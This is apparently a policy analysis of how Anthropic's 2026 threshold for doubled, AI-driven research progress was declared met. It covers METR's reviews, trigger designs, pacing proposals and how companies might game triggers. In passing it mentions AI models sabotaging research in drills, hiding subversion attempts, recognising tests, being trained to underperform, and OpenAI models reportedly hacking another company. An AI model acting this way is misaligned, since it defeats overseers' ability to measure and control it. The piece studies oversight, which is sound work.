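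Other observers still disagree widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, while the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Naam objects to the data behind many of the short forecasts, because horizons on OpenAI's real research grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. The 33-fold gap between those horizons and benchmark horizons is five doublings, which would add about a year and a half to the worked example even if both grew at the same speed.

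### Who makes the forecast

Forecasts disagree so much that a company can find a reasonable one to support almost any decision it prefers. Even estimates of the present leave a company some choice. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true factor as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible, but "about 2" would also have been defensible.

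A forecast leaves the company more choices, including the trend, the years of data, the model and the experts. Anthropic's policy uses the words "observe or expect" without specifying how likely a doubling must be to count as expected. Sarma and colleagues note that the wording of a question can move survey estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition of the technology stays the same. They recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. A company could also fix the method and the required probability in advance and publish each forecast, so that outsiders can later compare it with what happened.

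### Alert thresholds below a critical level

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are fixed levels based on a forecast, and how far they are set below the critical level depends on the expected pace of progress. Suppose the critical level is a time horizon of 333 hours and assessments take place every six months. With a doubling time of 105 days, the horizon grows 3.3-fold between assessments, so the alert threshold should be no higher than 100 hours. At twice that pace, the horizon grows 11-fold and the maximum threshold falls to 30 hours.

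Anthropic's early warning threshold has a similar purpose. A company should reach an early warning while the risk is low, so METR could call the July models low-risk and still think they had plausibly crossed the threshold. But the 113 days before METR published this view were long enough for time horizons to double once. An alert threshold must therefore allow for both the interval between tests and the time needed to reach a verdict.

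Sarma and colleagues make a related suggestion, that planners revise their forecasts when certain observable events occur. Their examples are AI completing multi-week software projects by itself and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They also warn that yearly reviews will be too slow if the most important advances come in the late 2020s. If Astra's horizon was one work week in September 2026, a horizon of two to four weeks is one or two doublings away, which puts the first of these events between December 2026 and April 2027.

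## How Anthropic's threshold came to be declared met

Three times in 2026, Anthropic publicly assessed how far it had automated its own research. In February it considered whether its models could do research by themselves (a level), in August whether they had doubled the speed of its research (a rate), and in November whether a doubling was on the way (a forecast). Only the November assessment led it to declare a threshold met.

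### The February report answers a question about level

Anthropic's first risk report, from February, argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, found the evidence inadequate, partly because the staff survey had a small sample and coarse answers. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's evidence to rely on.

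METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because other evidence had emerged since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. Relying on this evidence was reasonable for a model that outsiders had been using for three months. But a speed-up of AI research would begin with a model that only the company's staff can use, and no such public record exists for that kind of model.

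The more serious objection was that Anthropic had overlooked a large acceleration short of full automation. A model may make researchers faster even if it can't replace any of them. METR later dated the start of the rise in Anthropic's pace to about October 2025, so the report was probably right about the level when the rate was already changing.

In response to METR's criticism, Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR wrote a second version of its review to cover them. But the exchange took about three months, and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 before it ended.

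### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The second risk report, published on 14 August, covered February to July in 186 pages. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low" but with noticeably less conviction than before, partly because models had saturated its best task-based tests. Much therefore depended on how fast the research was going. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast as it would have been without AI.

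According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version had a central estimate just below 2 and included the statement that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR had calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic chose its wording because it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. By a rough calculation, if the estimate was 1.97 with a standard error of 0.33, about what METR's later interval for the AECI implies, there was a 46% chance that the true factor was at least 2. Lowering the estimate to 1.8 to allow for Anthropic's suspicion would still leave a 27% chance. The factor was probably below 2 in both cases, but few readers of the public report would have guessed that the chance of its having reached 2 was anywhere near one in four, let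 alone one in two.

In its 5 November review of this report, METR judged it plausible, but did not conclude, that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An early warning is meant to come before anyone is sure, and by this standard Anthropic's August statement gave too little warning.

### From "may imminently meet" to met

Anthropic's next statements appeared in documents for investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing companies make before selling shares to the public, is dated 26 October. Anthropic soon amended the filing and added text on AI safety, as Rijo (2026) reported on 3 November in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. In the amended version, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold of doubled progress.

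METR published its assessment two days later. On 6 November, Cotra compared the assessment with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in a second amendment. According to Zinner, the company based this on its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", not on observations of its current models.

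The system card (safety documentation) for Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was dated one day earlier. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

The table puts the year's judgements in order.

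| Date | Event | Part of the threshold at issue | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's pace starts to rise, by METR's later dating | Rate | None yet |
| February 2026 | First risk report | Level | Far from full automation |
| May | METR's review | Level | Agrees, on other evidence, and objects that the report ignores partial acceleration |
| 14 August | Second risk report | Rate | Below 2 in public, just below 2 in private |
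| By 3 November | First amended filing | Forecast | "May imminently meet" |
| 5 November | METR's review and assessment | Rate | Early warning plausibly crossed by July, pace roughly doubled by October |
| 6 November | Cotra's post | Rate | Crossed |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | One model's contribution | Not met, but uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amended filing | Forecast | Met |

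### When each part could have fired

The level part of the current policy has not fired and was not close to firing. It requires AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, and METR found in October that AI was still mainly helping people do the research. In February, Anthropic had dropped an older level trigger, AI that can do the work of an entry-level researcher. It would have been much harder to show that this trigger had not been met, because the old policy required Anthropic to show that a model was well below the threshold, and four of the 18 staff polled about Claude Mythos Preview thought that three months of scaffold improvements would enable it to do that work.

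When the rate part fires depends on how the company treats uncertainty. If the rule fires when the central estimate reaches 2, it had not fired by 10 November, since METR's estimate from the AECI was 1.9. If it fires when the company can no longer exclude a factor of 2, it should have fired by August, when Anthropic called that factor plausible. A threshold of 1.5 could have fired as early as April, based on the slope ratio of 1.86 that Anthropic calculated around the release of Mythos Preview, though that figure still relied on very few models.

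The forecast part of the threshold could also have been met in August. A factor of 1.97 has to rise by only 1.5% to reach 2, and an estimate of 1.8 by 11%. To forecast that the factor would stay below 2, Anthropic would have needed a reason to think that the acceleration was about to stop. The policy also requires that still greater acceleration seem likely, and Anthropic may have doubted this in August. It is hard to tell whether it did, because its forecasts are among the evidence it redacted. In the 88 days between 14 August and 10 November, a company working at twice its old pace would make about as much progress as it used to make in six months.

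The published estimates did not rise during those three months. METR derived 1.97 from the private August report. Mowshowitz recounts that Anthropic reported at least 1.5 in its late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the system card for a Haiku model. METR then published 1.9. The methods differ, so these numbers don't show a slowdown either. But an outsider relying on them would have had no reason to answer "not yet" in August and "met" in November. The change came from Anthropic's expectations for models that the public had not seen.

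### Words that allow two answers

Much of the disagreement is about the word "expect". The phrase "may imminently meet" in Anthropic's first amendment is odd, because expecting a doubling is already enough to meet the threshold. If the company was confident at the start of November that its progress would soon double, it had met the threshold then. The phrase makes sense only if Anthropic thought a doubling was possible but not yet likely enough to count as expected. Anthropic has not said how likely that is, so outsiders cannot tell whether its estimate rose in a week from 40% to 60% or from 85% to 95%.

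The publication of METR's findings probably doesn't explain the change by itself. Anthropic had to read the assessment to redact it, so the company knew the main results before 5 November. It may have needed the extra days to make an internal decision. It may also have found the cautious wording harder to defend once METR and Cotra had published.

Whether progress has doubled also depends on the baseline. In Cotra's summary, the policy requires that overall progress run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that AI plausibly explain the change. METR's overall judgement of "about twice as fast", mostly because of AI, meets both conditions. But the July policy also requires twice the rate that Anthropic would expect at present without significant help from AI, which can be a much higher bar.

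If AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, Anthropic would have run at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Twice that is nearly 2.4, well above the measured 1.9. In general, if *F* is the acceleration factor and AI causes 80% of the increase, the condition is

F ≥ 2 × (1 + 0.2 × (F − 1))

which holds only if *F* is at least 2.7. METR's interval for the AECI, from 1.5 to 2.8, includes both 2 and 2.7. Cotra's reading is therefore sound if "without AI" means the old trend, but premature if it means what Anthropic's larger staff could achieve today with no AI.

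This gives Anthropic a better defence of its August statement than it seems to have offered. The public report compared research with AI to research without it. On that comparison, METR's October figures imply a factor of only about 1.6, which supports Anthropic's suspicion that its private estimate was too high. The same reading may explain why the company relied on expected progress in November, since current models had not clearly met the condition.

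The condition on cause was also open to dispute. Rijo highlights $5 billion of short-term compute in the amended filing, enough to turn a second-quarter operating profit into a third-quarter loss. If much of that compute went to research experiments, AI's share of the acceleration was smaller than METR thought, as Tadepalli argues. If it mostly served customers, the spending has little to do with the threshold.

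The Mythos 5.2 system card raises a further problem, because a rate of progress describes a company rather than a model. A new model can speed up only the research that follows it. To judge whether Mythos 5.2 meets the threshold, Anthropic has to predict how fast its next models will improve with Mythos 5.2's help and compare that with how fast they would improve without it. This forecast is harder than one for the company as a whole. A company whose safety policy applies a rate threshold to single models will therefore tend to conclude that each one falls short, even while its overall progress speeds up.

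### Evidence that only Anthropic and METR have seen

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, wrote that the company redacted details because they were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check. METR reported this explanation without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

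The second ground deserves some weight, because publishing a document that explains which techniques doubled the speed of research could spread the acceleration that the trigger is meant to control. But this concern doesn't apply to results such as the central estimate of just below 2, which contains no information about how to build a model. Anthropic let METR disclose that estimate in November, and could almost certainly have published it in August.

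Anthropic's redactions make its forecasts harder for outsiders to check than the measured rate of progress. METR could publish its AECI estimate and the chart behind it, which others have since reanalysed. But Anthropic declared the threshold met because of future models, not the measured rate, and METR could not describe the forecasts it received for one such model. Outsiders therefore cannot check the basis for Anthropic's declaration.

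The terms of outside review were changing at the same time. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication altogether. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. METR had much more access for the November work, yet most of the best evidence was redacted. The earlier review had less to redact because the three METR researchers based it on the internal report alone. A company that gives an evaluator more sensitive data will probably redact more, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness.

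Confidential review by a public body would avoid part of this conflict. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. If legislators kept the forecasts secret, they could examine them without revealing them to competitors. They would still need technical staff to interpret the forecasts, because even METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure what to make of the redacted evidence.

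### A company ruling on itself

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives outside reviewers a role, with sections on how to select them and what access they get. But METR could only publish an opinion, and Anthropic made the determination. Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the closest thing to an independent judge within Anthropic. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect a majority of its board. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, they could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. The founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. McCandlish, the officer responsible for the safety policy, is a co-founder and therefore one of the people who control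 the company.

The obvious worry is that a company will deny having crossed its own threshold, and Anthropic had a lot of money at stake. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, set out a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 to $62.5 billion before fees. According to Rijo, Anthropic had also committed to spend $895.4 billion on compute. Much of that spending would be hard to justify if the company stopped building better models.

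Yet Anthropic declared the threshold met one week before that amendment, so its incentives can't all have favoured denial. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the core of the company's business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. To an investor who accepts this plan, doubled progress is good news. Investors can also sue over a risk a prospectus leaves out but rarely over one it includes, so its lawyers have reason to disclose early. A voluntary risk report doesn't create that pressure. This may be why Anthropic used bolder language in its filings than in its August report, though the evidence had also grown in the meantime.

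Declaring the threshold met also committed Anthropic to little. Before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic was committed to pausing development if it lacked the required safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, lists this commitment among the main things that changed. Under the current version, meeting the threshold leads to security work, monitoring and an externally reviewed risk report, and to a delay only in two narrow situations. If the declaration had required a halt in the middle of a share sale, the same people looking at the same forecasts might well have waited for a clearer measurement. The November declaration therefore shows that a company will declare a forecast trigger met when little follows from it, but it is much weaker evidence about a trigger that requires a drastic response.

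### After the declaration

Anthropic went ahead with the share sale and announced no pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on 12 September for the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", while METR was still working inside the company. But Mowshowitz reads the October filing as a refusal to slow down unilaterally. Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own, but its other proposals would have to apply to the whole industry.

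As its next scheduled step, Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, 66 days after the declaration. If it is still improving its models at twice the old pace, it will have made as much progress in those 66 days as it used to make in more than four months.

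## Combining level, rate and forecast triggers

Anthropic's threshold combines level, rate and forecast triggers, and in November 2026 only the forecast trigger had clearly fired. Whether this works better than a single trigger depends on how the company combines them. This is easier to see in an invented example, where the true course of events is known.

### Five triggers in a toy model

Suppose that progress runs at the baseline rate until month 0 and then takes one of three courses:

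- **The climb:** the rate doubles every year.
- **The jump:** the rate rises evenly from 1 to 5 times the baseline within three months and stays there.
- **The compute year:** the rate is twice the baseline for one year, only because the company bought more chips, and then falls back to 1.

Serious danger begins three baseline-years above the level of month 0, regardless of how AI reaches that level. The company needs four months to prepare, so an alarm that leaves less time is late. An alarm more than a year before the danger begins counts as false, because the company would take on the burden of responding long before it needed to.

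The rate trigger fires when progress over the last eight months has averaged twice the baseline rate. The well-placed level trigger is set at two baseline-years, which leaves a margin of one baseline-year. Of the two other level triggers, one is set a baseline-year too low and fires too early, and the other is set a baseline-year too high and fires too late. The forecast trigger fires when the danger is at most eight months away at the current pace. The table shows when each trigger fires, to the nearest half-month.

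| Trigger | Climb | Jump | Compute year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Danger begins* | *19.5* | *8.5* | *24* |
| Rate | 16 (late) | 3.5 | 8 (false alarm) |
| Level, too early | 9 | 3.5 | 6 (false alarm) |
| Level, well placed | 15 | 6 (late) | 12 |
| Level, too late | 19.5 (late) | 8.5 (late) | 24 (late) |
| Forecast | 13 | 2 | 10 (false alarm) |

By the time the rate trigger fires, AI has made about 2.2 baseline-years of progress in the climb, 1.0 in the jump and 1.3 in the compute year. The trigger fires after the least progress in the jump because a fivefold rate raises the average quickly. In the climb, the rate passes 2 in month 12, but the average doesn't pass 2 until four months later. These delays come from averaging alone, and the scatter of real model releases would make them longer.

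The well-placed level trigger fires too late in the jump because its margin of one baseline-year lasts only two and a half months at a fivefold rate. The early trigger gives enough warning in both the climb and the jump. But if progress never sped up, it would fire in month 12, two years before the danger.

The forecast trigger gives a false alarm in the compute year because it assumes that the doubled pace will last. With a horizon of only five months, it would fire in months 15, 3.5 and 19 and be right every time. This overstates how well it would perform in practice, because the forecast always uses the exact current pace. If the pace had to be estimated from the previous four months, the alarms in the climb and the jump would each give slightly less than four months of warning. Real forecasters in 2026 made much larger errors.

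### Either condition or both

Either of Davidson's two warning signs, one based on rate and the other on level, is enough on its own. Anthropic's rule for doubled progress requires several conditions to hold together, including that AI is a plausible cause. The next table combines the toy model's rate trigger with its well-placed level trigger.

| Rule | Climb | Jump | Compute year |
|---|---|---|---|
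| Rate or level | 15 | 3.5 | 8 (false alarm) |
| Rate and level | 16 (late) | 6 (late) | 12 |
| Rate with AI as the cause, or level | 15 | 3.5 | 12 |

Accepting either condition catches both real accelerations but keeps the rate trigger's false alarm. Requiring both conditions removes the false alarm but makes the other two alarms late. The last rule, which fires on either the level trigger or a rate trigger that excludes growth in chips, is right in all three cases. It needs the level trigger because this rate trigger alone would never fire in the compute year, and the danger would arrive in month 24 without warning.

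The last rule also assumes that the company recognises the cause at once, but METR's team spent eleven weeks on its assessment of Anthropic. If the investigation took three months, the level trigger would fire before the rate trigger in the jump scenario, but only in month 6, which is late. Davidson's proposal avoids this delay by having the company pause while it looks for the cause.

Measurement errors add another trade-off. Suppose that one case in four is a real acceleration, and that each of the two triggers detects 80% of real accelerations and gives a false alarm in 10% of other cases. Suppose also that their errors are independent. The losses below are averages per case, with a false alarm counted as 1.

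| Rule | Detected | False alarms | Cost if a miss is as bad as a false alarm | Cost if a miss is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 80% | 10% | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Either of two | 96% | 19% | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Both of two | 64% | 1% | 0.10 | 0.91 |

With these numbers, accepting either trigger is best if a miss is more than about 1.7 times as harmful as a false alarm. A miss is surely worse than that when the response is some extra security work. This is less obvious when the response is a long halt, and a company that considers a halt about as harmful as a miss should require both triggers.

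A second trigger adds less if it uses the same data as the first, because one inflated score for a new model raises the measured level, rate and forecast together. Two separate indices are better, though they can disagree. IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank) noted in August 2026 that Anthropic's own benchmarks showed a faster trend since the Mythos models, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speed-up. A rule that accepted either index could have fired that month, but a rule that required both could not. METR's later estimate supports accepting either index, at least for Anthropic.

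### A level to prepare, a rate to restrict

A company can also attach different responses to different triggers. In the toy model, it could start its four months of preparation when the early level trigger fires. It would restrict development only after the rate trigger fired and a three-month investigation found that AI was the cause.

| Step | Climb | Jump | Compute year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation starts | 9 | 3.5 | 6 |
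| Preparation finished | 13 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Restriction starts | 19 | 6.5 | Never |
| *Danger begins* | *19.5* | *8.5* | *24* |

The safeguards are ready before the danger in every case, even with the slow investigation. In the compute year, the false alarm only makes the company prepare a year earlier than it needs to. The combined triggers are weakest in the climb, where the restriction starts just two weeks before the danger, so the safeguards have to work almost without it.

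This staging departs from the original idea of a tripwire, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described as a capability that calls for strong and potentially costly protective measures. If the first response is costly, people have a reason to set the tripwire high or to dispute that AI has reached it. A low-cost first step weakens that incentive, but it also commits the company to less.

### Limiting the pace instead of halting

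In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "pacing" automated AI development. The letter does not specify what pace would be too fast. One signatory, the policy analyst Dean Ball, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Another commentator in that piece admits to having no idea how to measure such a speed limit.

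IFP interprets pacing as a set of thresholds at which companies would redirect resources without stopping work. If automated research crossed a threshold, companies would shift staff and chips towards serving customers, building applications, or making further automation safer. IFP does not think present evidence justifies doing this, but it wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write the guidelines in advance.

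AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) sets out four possible rules for American companies:

- **A pause:** companies stop improving their models, for example by using all their computation to serve customers.
- **Compute floors:** at least 70% of a company's computation serves customers and at least 25% goes to safety research whose results the company publishes. That leaves 5% for making models more capable.
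- **Older models only:** companies may use AI for research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A risk cap:** outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company must keep it below a limit such as 1% a month.

Compute floors would slow automated research more than human research. The group assumes that discoveries from the safety work are worth another 5% of computation, so the company effectively keeps 10% for capabilities. If it previously spent half of its computation on capabilities, that is a fifth of the old amount. In the formula Greenblatt used, software progress would fall to about half its old pace if people did all the research (0.2^0.45 ≈ 0.48), and to a fifth if AI running on the same chips did all of it.

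The rule on older models needs no trigger because it tightens automatically as progress speeds up. A nine-month-old model is three quarters of a baseline-year behind the newest one at the baseline rate of progress, and almost four baseline-years behind at five times that rate. The rule imposes little burden if progress never accelerates, so people who doubt that it will may find the rule easier to accept. But auditors would have to judge which uses of AI count as research.

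A risk cap comes closest to what the group wants to control. It would reward a company for choosing a safer design or withdrawing a model that misbehaved, which a speed limit would not. It also relies most on judgement. The group worries that companies would press the assessors for low estimates and that a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked.

felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, combines a cap with a tax. A hard cap on research compute would guard against sudden catastrophes, and below it a tax that rises with research compute would give society time to adapt. A separate limit on single training runs would stop a company from spending its whole allowance on one huge model. Companies could earn a higher cap by showing that they can manage faster progress safely. Because political decisions are slow, felipecalerof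 suggests circuit-breakers that tighten the limits automatically when measurements pass set values. No single measurement is best for this, so the proposal would watch researcher uplift, the share of computation that goes to AI doing research inside the company, and the growth of an index such as Epoch AI's.

Some proposals would apply to several countries. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Plan A, a verified deal between the United States and China that would keep progress near its historical pace, so that superintelligence arrived around 2040. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes limiting how often companies move to a new generation of leading models, because anyone can observe the dates of those moves. Limiting frequency alone would not be enough, since a company could make each step larger.

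### Fourteen metrics and what each could do

A combined rule needs several kinds of evidence. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for tracking automated AI research and say they are most useful together. They do not assign the metrics to triggers, so the roles below are based on what each one measures. "Cause" means a metric helps explain an acceleration. "Response" means it shows how well oversight is working, and so how strict the response needs to be.

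| Metric | Possible role | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Level, forecast | Models may have seen the tasks in training |
| Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | Level | People's skills differ between trials |
| AI's part in major research decisions | Level | Staff may understate it |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | Level | Practice may differ from the written rules |
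| Yearly fall in the computation needed for a given result | Rate | Larger training runs can also cause it |
| Staff surveys on AI use and speed-up | Forecast | Answers are subjective |
| How researchers spend their time | Cause | Company priorities also change it |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Cause | Staff may grow until automation is nearly complete |
| Division of computation among activities | Cause | Companies classify activities differently |
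| Computation's share of research spending | Cause | Chip prices also change it |
| Drills in which an AI tries to sabotage research | Response | Drills are less realistic than real work |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Response | Models may recognise the tests |
| Defects in research work done by AI | Response | People disagree about what counts as a defect |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Response | AI may hide them |

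Only one of the fourteen measures tracks the rate of progress directly, and Chan and colleagues warn that many of the metrics show automation only after it has happened. Four or five could provide the evidence about cause that a rate trigger needs. Companies can fairly easily collect the figures on staff, computation and spending, and outsiders can estimate the first two from public sources.

They also warn that any rule that counts automated tasks can mislead. AI could do nearly all of the research while people still did one essential part, such as setting its direction. The metrics would then show almost complete automation even though progress had not sped up. If AI took over that last part, progress could speed up dramatically while the metrics hardly moved. A company could guard against this by listing the tasks that still limit the pace of research and setting a level trigger on each.

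Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive metrics to governments in confidence, perhaps only as industry totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but a trigger that applies to individual companies needs each company's figures.

### Ways to game a trigger

Companies collect most of this evidence themselves. Chan and colleagues expect that some might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and a company can do this without falsifying any numbers.

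If outsiders see each model three months after the company starts using it, the toy model's rate trigger fires in month 6.5 of the jump instead of month 3.5, which leaves two months before the danger. A trigger should therefore cover internal models from the day staff can use them. The rule on older models would also help, because the public could have a model before the company was allowed to use it for research.

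A company could leave a benchmark out of the index because its models improved unusually fast on it, or train a model to do badly on research tasks. The AI Futures Project recommends including private benchmarks in the index. It also suggests giving a model extra training on research tasks to reveal hidden ability, and having AI auditors search the company's records for signs that it trained the model to underperform.

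A baseline that moves forward can hide even the climb. If the company always compares the last eight months with the twelve months before them, the measured factor never rises above about 1.8, so a trigger set at 2 never fires.

Limits on research compute give a company reason to record research as customer service or to split itself into several firms. felipecalerof suggests a rough check that subtracts the computation used to serve customers from the total the company owns. This check fails if the customer figure is false, and a company might also learn from the data its customers generate. The AI Futures Project would forbid training on such data and give auditors the same access as a privileged employee.

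A company can delay measurement by scheduling a test late, disputing the result or taking a long time over redactions. Delays also happen without bad faith. METR's verdict on the models of 15 July, for example, came out in November. A rule could discourage stalling by treating a missing measurement as a positive one, so that the trigger fires if no valid result is available by a set date. The evaluators would also need a deadline, because otherwise a slow review could be enough to fire the trigger.

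A company can evade a rule that requires both a level and a rate by suppressing only one of them. If either is enough to trigger the rule, the company has to suppress both. The either-or rule is therefore harder to evade, but easier for a rival or a hostile official to set off with one doubtful measurement.

### The case against waiting for a trigger

*There is no IQ for AI* argues that no single test score will ever show the whole world that AI has become dangerous. People may also agree that a threshold has been crossed only after the warning has stopped being useful. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, but warns that AI may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time people agree that this has happened.

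Progress could also speed up far more than it does in the toy model's jump. Mowshowitz quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who expects fully automated research to bring a step as large as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours, compared with every three to six months before. That is roughly a hundredfold speedup. With that speedup, the toy model's rate trigger would fire after two and a half days, and the danger would follow about a week later. Even a perfect rate trigger would fire too late for a company that needed four months to prepare.

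The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving goes further and argues that nobody at a leading company should be doing capabilities research now. He thinks the danger is already great enough for a company to stop alone, and that each company that stops makes it easier for the others to do the same. Mowshowitz did not yet agree in August, but he had become much less sure of his position after OpenAI's models hacked another company.

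These arguments show that rate triggers can fire too late for sudden accelerations and that people may dispute any trigger. They are weaker against a level trigger with a low threshold that can fire long before a jump and requires only a modest response. Whether an immediate halt is better depends mainly on how close the danger is, which no trigger can determine.

### The case against acting early

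IFP stresses that a slowdown would delay benefits such as economic growth and new cures. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports building the ability to restrain AI but concedes that the trade-offs could still make the available options not worth using. A slowdown triggered by a false alarm would therefore do harm even if development later resumed.

felipecalerof adds that an early pause may gain nothing when time matters most. In the toy model's climb, a six-month pause at month 0 postpones the danger by six months, but the last baseline-year before the danger still lasts only four and a half months. Halving the pace during that baseline-year would stretch it to nine months. An early pause might even shorten it. Chips and research methods would keep improving during the pause, and the company could use all those improvements at once when it ended, so progress would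 be faster than before. felipecalerof calls this stored-up progress an overhang.

This is a good argument against short pauses for work that needs more advanced models, such as experiments on how those models misbehave. It is much weaker against pauses for work that a company can do today. If the company used the six months to finish its four months of preparation, the pause would have served its purpose, however early it came. felipecalerof also accepts that a full pause could be right if harm would come suddenly and without a good early sign, which is the situation opponents of waiting describe.

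Some staff at the AI Futures Project think slowing development aggressively now would clearly be good, while others think it would make little difference or help slightly. They all support starting a moderate slowdown immediately, such as by reserving 5 to 20% of computation for published safety research, so that companies and regulators learn how to run the stricter version.
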